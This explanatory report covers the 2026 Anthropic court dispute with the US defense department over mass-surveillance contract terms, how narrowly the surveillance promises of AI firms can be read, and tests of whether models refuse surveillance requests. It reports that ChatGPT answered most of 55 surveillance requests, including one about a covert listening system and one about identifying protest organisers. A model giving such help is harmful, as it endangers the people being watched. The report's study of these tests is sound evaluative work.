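Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the government's demands or risk the label. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the government could even apply the label to an online software provider that can cut off customers who do not pay.

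The difference in the statutes' wording explains most of the conflict between the rulings, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the statute she considered. The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the wording does not explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, and noted that the department had tolerated the company's advocacy for years. One likely reason they disagreed is that Lin also had to judge Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which went well beyond choosing a supplier.

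*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive, a small sample. Unless the court changes the result, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

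The two rulings also leave suppliers with an awkward choice. Lin accepted that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the department's usage policy and could not see how the department used Claude. This helped Anthropic in court, but it also means the ban on surveillance depended on the department's honesty. The D.C. Circuit thought Anthropic could enforce its terms through training, and treated that ability as part of the risk. On that view, the government has stronger grounds to exclude a company that is better able to enforce its promise.

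### What other companies promised

OpenAI's contracts with the department allow "no use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance", according to principles the company published on 8 July, which are quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contracts also rule out using the technology to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, OpenAI therefore obtained at least as much as Anthropic had asked for.

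The quoted sentence does not define surveillance. If both sides take "mass surveillance" to mean something already illegal, as Parnell did, a contract can forbid it and still permit every lawful use, so the promise would add nothing to the law. In a February memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". His judgement is weak evidence because he runs a competitor and wrote the memo months before OpenAI published its principles. The definitions in the contracts would show whether he was right.

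Google's 2018 AI Principles ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" but did not specify whose norms counted. The company removed that commitment in February 2025. Hegseth told Anthropic that none of the department's other suppliers had ever raised the same concerns, and his January order requires all of them to accept the "any lawful use" clause.

Each word in a promise can have a narrow reading that leaves a great deal permitted:

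| Word | Narrow reading | What the company could still help with |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Intercepting messages or recording people | Analysing records the government has bought |
| Mass | Keeping a file on everybody | Searching everybody's records for people who fit a rule |
| Domestic | Watching Americans inside the United States | Watching foreigners, including their messages to Americans |
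| Unlawful | Whatever Congress or the courts have forbidden | Whatever they have not yet considered |

The first reading has support in American law. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines "electronic surveillance" by how the government acquires information, so analysing a purchased database falls outside the definition. The second reading can hide the scale of a search. If a rule flags one resident in 200, an agency can say it is investigating 1.7 million suspects, even though its software has examined the records of all 340 million.

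Anthropic's own promise is narrow in one of these ways, because it protects only Americans. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and the promise does not protect someone in Karachi or Berlin, however closely an American agency watches them. A stronger promise would cover analysis as well as collection, mention data that an agency buys, and let someone outside the agency check how it uses the model.

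### Whether the models refuse

A company can also train a model to refuse requests for help with surveillance. Hussain tested how ChatGPT responds to such requests by sending it 55 plain ones in the spring of 2026, through the public website and without logging in. It gave substantive guidance for 33 of them (60%).

| Kind of request | Answered | Asked |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that combine several kinds of surveillance | 4 | 4 |
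| Surveillance infrastructure | 6 | 7 |
| Disinformation and censorship | 4 | 11 |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 2 | 7 |

The other 26 requests concerned code, targeting individuals and inferring private traits. ChatGPT answered all but one of the requests about infrastructure, where the purpose is often unclear. For example, a city engineer might have a legitimate reason to ask how to design a network of number-plate cameras, but a secret police force might ask the same question. ChatGPT also answered a request for a covert listening system in a flat, which has few innocent uses. In another case it declined to explain how to suppress dissidents, then described how a government's systems would identify protest organisers.

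The 60% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance, because Hussain chose the requests to cover a wide range of systems, and a different set would have produced a different rate. Each request went to one product, once, and OpenAI does not disclose which version of the model answered. Even if the 55 requests had been a random sample, the true rate could have been from about 47% to 73%. The scoring is more reliable than the sampling, since a person read every answer and an automated classifier reached a similar figure of 57%.

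Other tests use clearer cases or more models. SocialHarmBench has 585 requests on seven political and social topics, including surveillance, and leaves out any that could plausibly be innocent. The "Dictatorship Eval" measures how language models respond to authoritarian requests of increasing difficulty, including tasks for mass surveillance and repression. Comparing models is more useful to an assessor than scoring one product, because an official can try another model if one refuses.

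None of these tests reproduces the conditions inside a government. Agencies may get a version with fewer restrictions, as the department did with Claude. A model may also see only a small part of a project, as in the tax example, where each AI agent carries out one lawful audit. Training a model to refuse anything suspicious would catch more abuses but also block more legitimate work, as happened at the public health agency.

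### What one refusal achieves

The department had a deal with another supplier within hours of breaking with Anthropic. Similarly, Google's contract for Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone images, ended in 2019 after staff protests, but Hussain notes that the programme continued. By early 2026 the software company Palantir was running a Maven system that reportedly used a language model to search and summarise intelligence reports.

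Suppose five companies could do a job and each has an 80% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is about 33%. With ten companies, it is about 11%. Open models reduce the chance further, because their developers cannot take them back from an agency that has downloaded them. For tasks that an open model does well enough, such as sorting messages by topic, a government might still go ahead even if every commercial supplier refused.

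However, companies watch what happens to one another, so the first refusal can make the next one more or less likely. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The dispute may also have influenced OpenAI's decision in July to publish a ban on mass domestic surveillance, though OpenAI might have wanted the ban anyway.

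Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the punishment could lose it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It could absorb such losses because most of its value did not depend on those contracts. Investors valued it at more than $900 billion by the time of the September ruling and at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. A small firm that sells mainly to the military could not take the same risk, and after that ruling its lawyers would probably tell it to sign.

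A refusal can still delay a surveillance programme when the supplier is hard to replace. The department allowed itself six months to remove Claude, and Anthropic's clearance for top secret work had taken 18 months of vetting. If only two or three companies had a sufficiently capable model and the necessary clearance, a joint refusal could delay a programme for a year or more. The delay would achieve little unless courts or legislators acted during it.

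The dispute also revealed information that normally stays secret in contract negotiations. Americans learned that the department would not accept Anthropic's written exclusion of mass surveillance, even though it said it had no interest in such surveillance. They also heard the head of a major supplier explain what AI could do with data the government can legally buy. These disclosures gave Congress a reason to decide what the law should allow, though they did not prevent any surveillance.

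Letting companies decide whether to help with surveillance has drawbacks even for people who agree with Anthropic's refusal. A company that can refuse can also refuse to help a lawful investigation, perhaps to please investors or another government, and voters cannot remove its directors. Anthropic could refuse publicly because newspapers could publish its reasons and judges could rule against the president. A Chinese company that refused the police in Xinjiang could not count on the press or the courts in this way.
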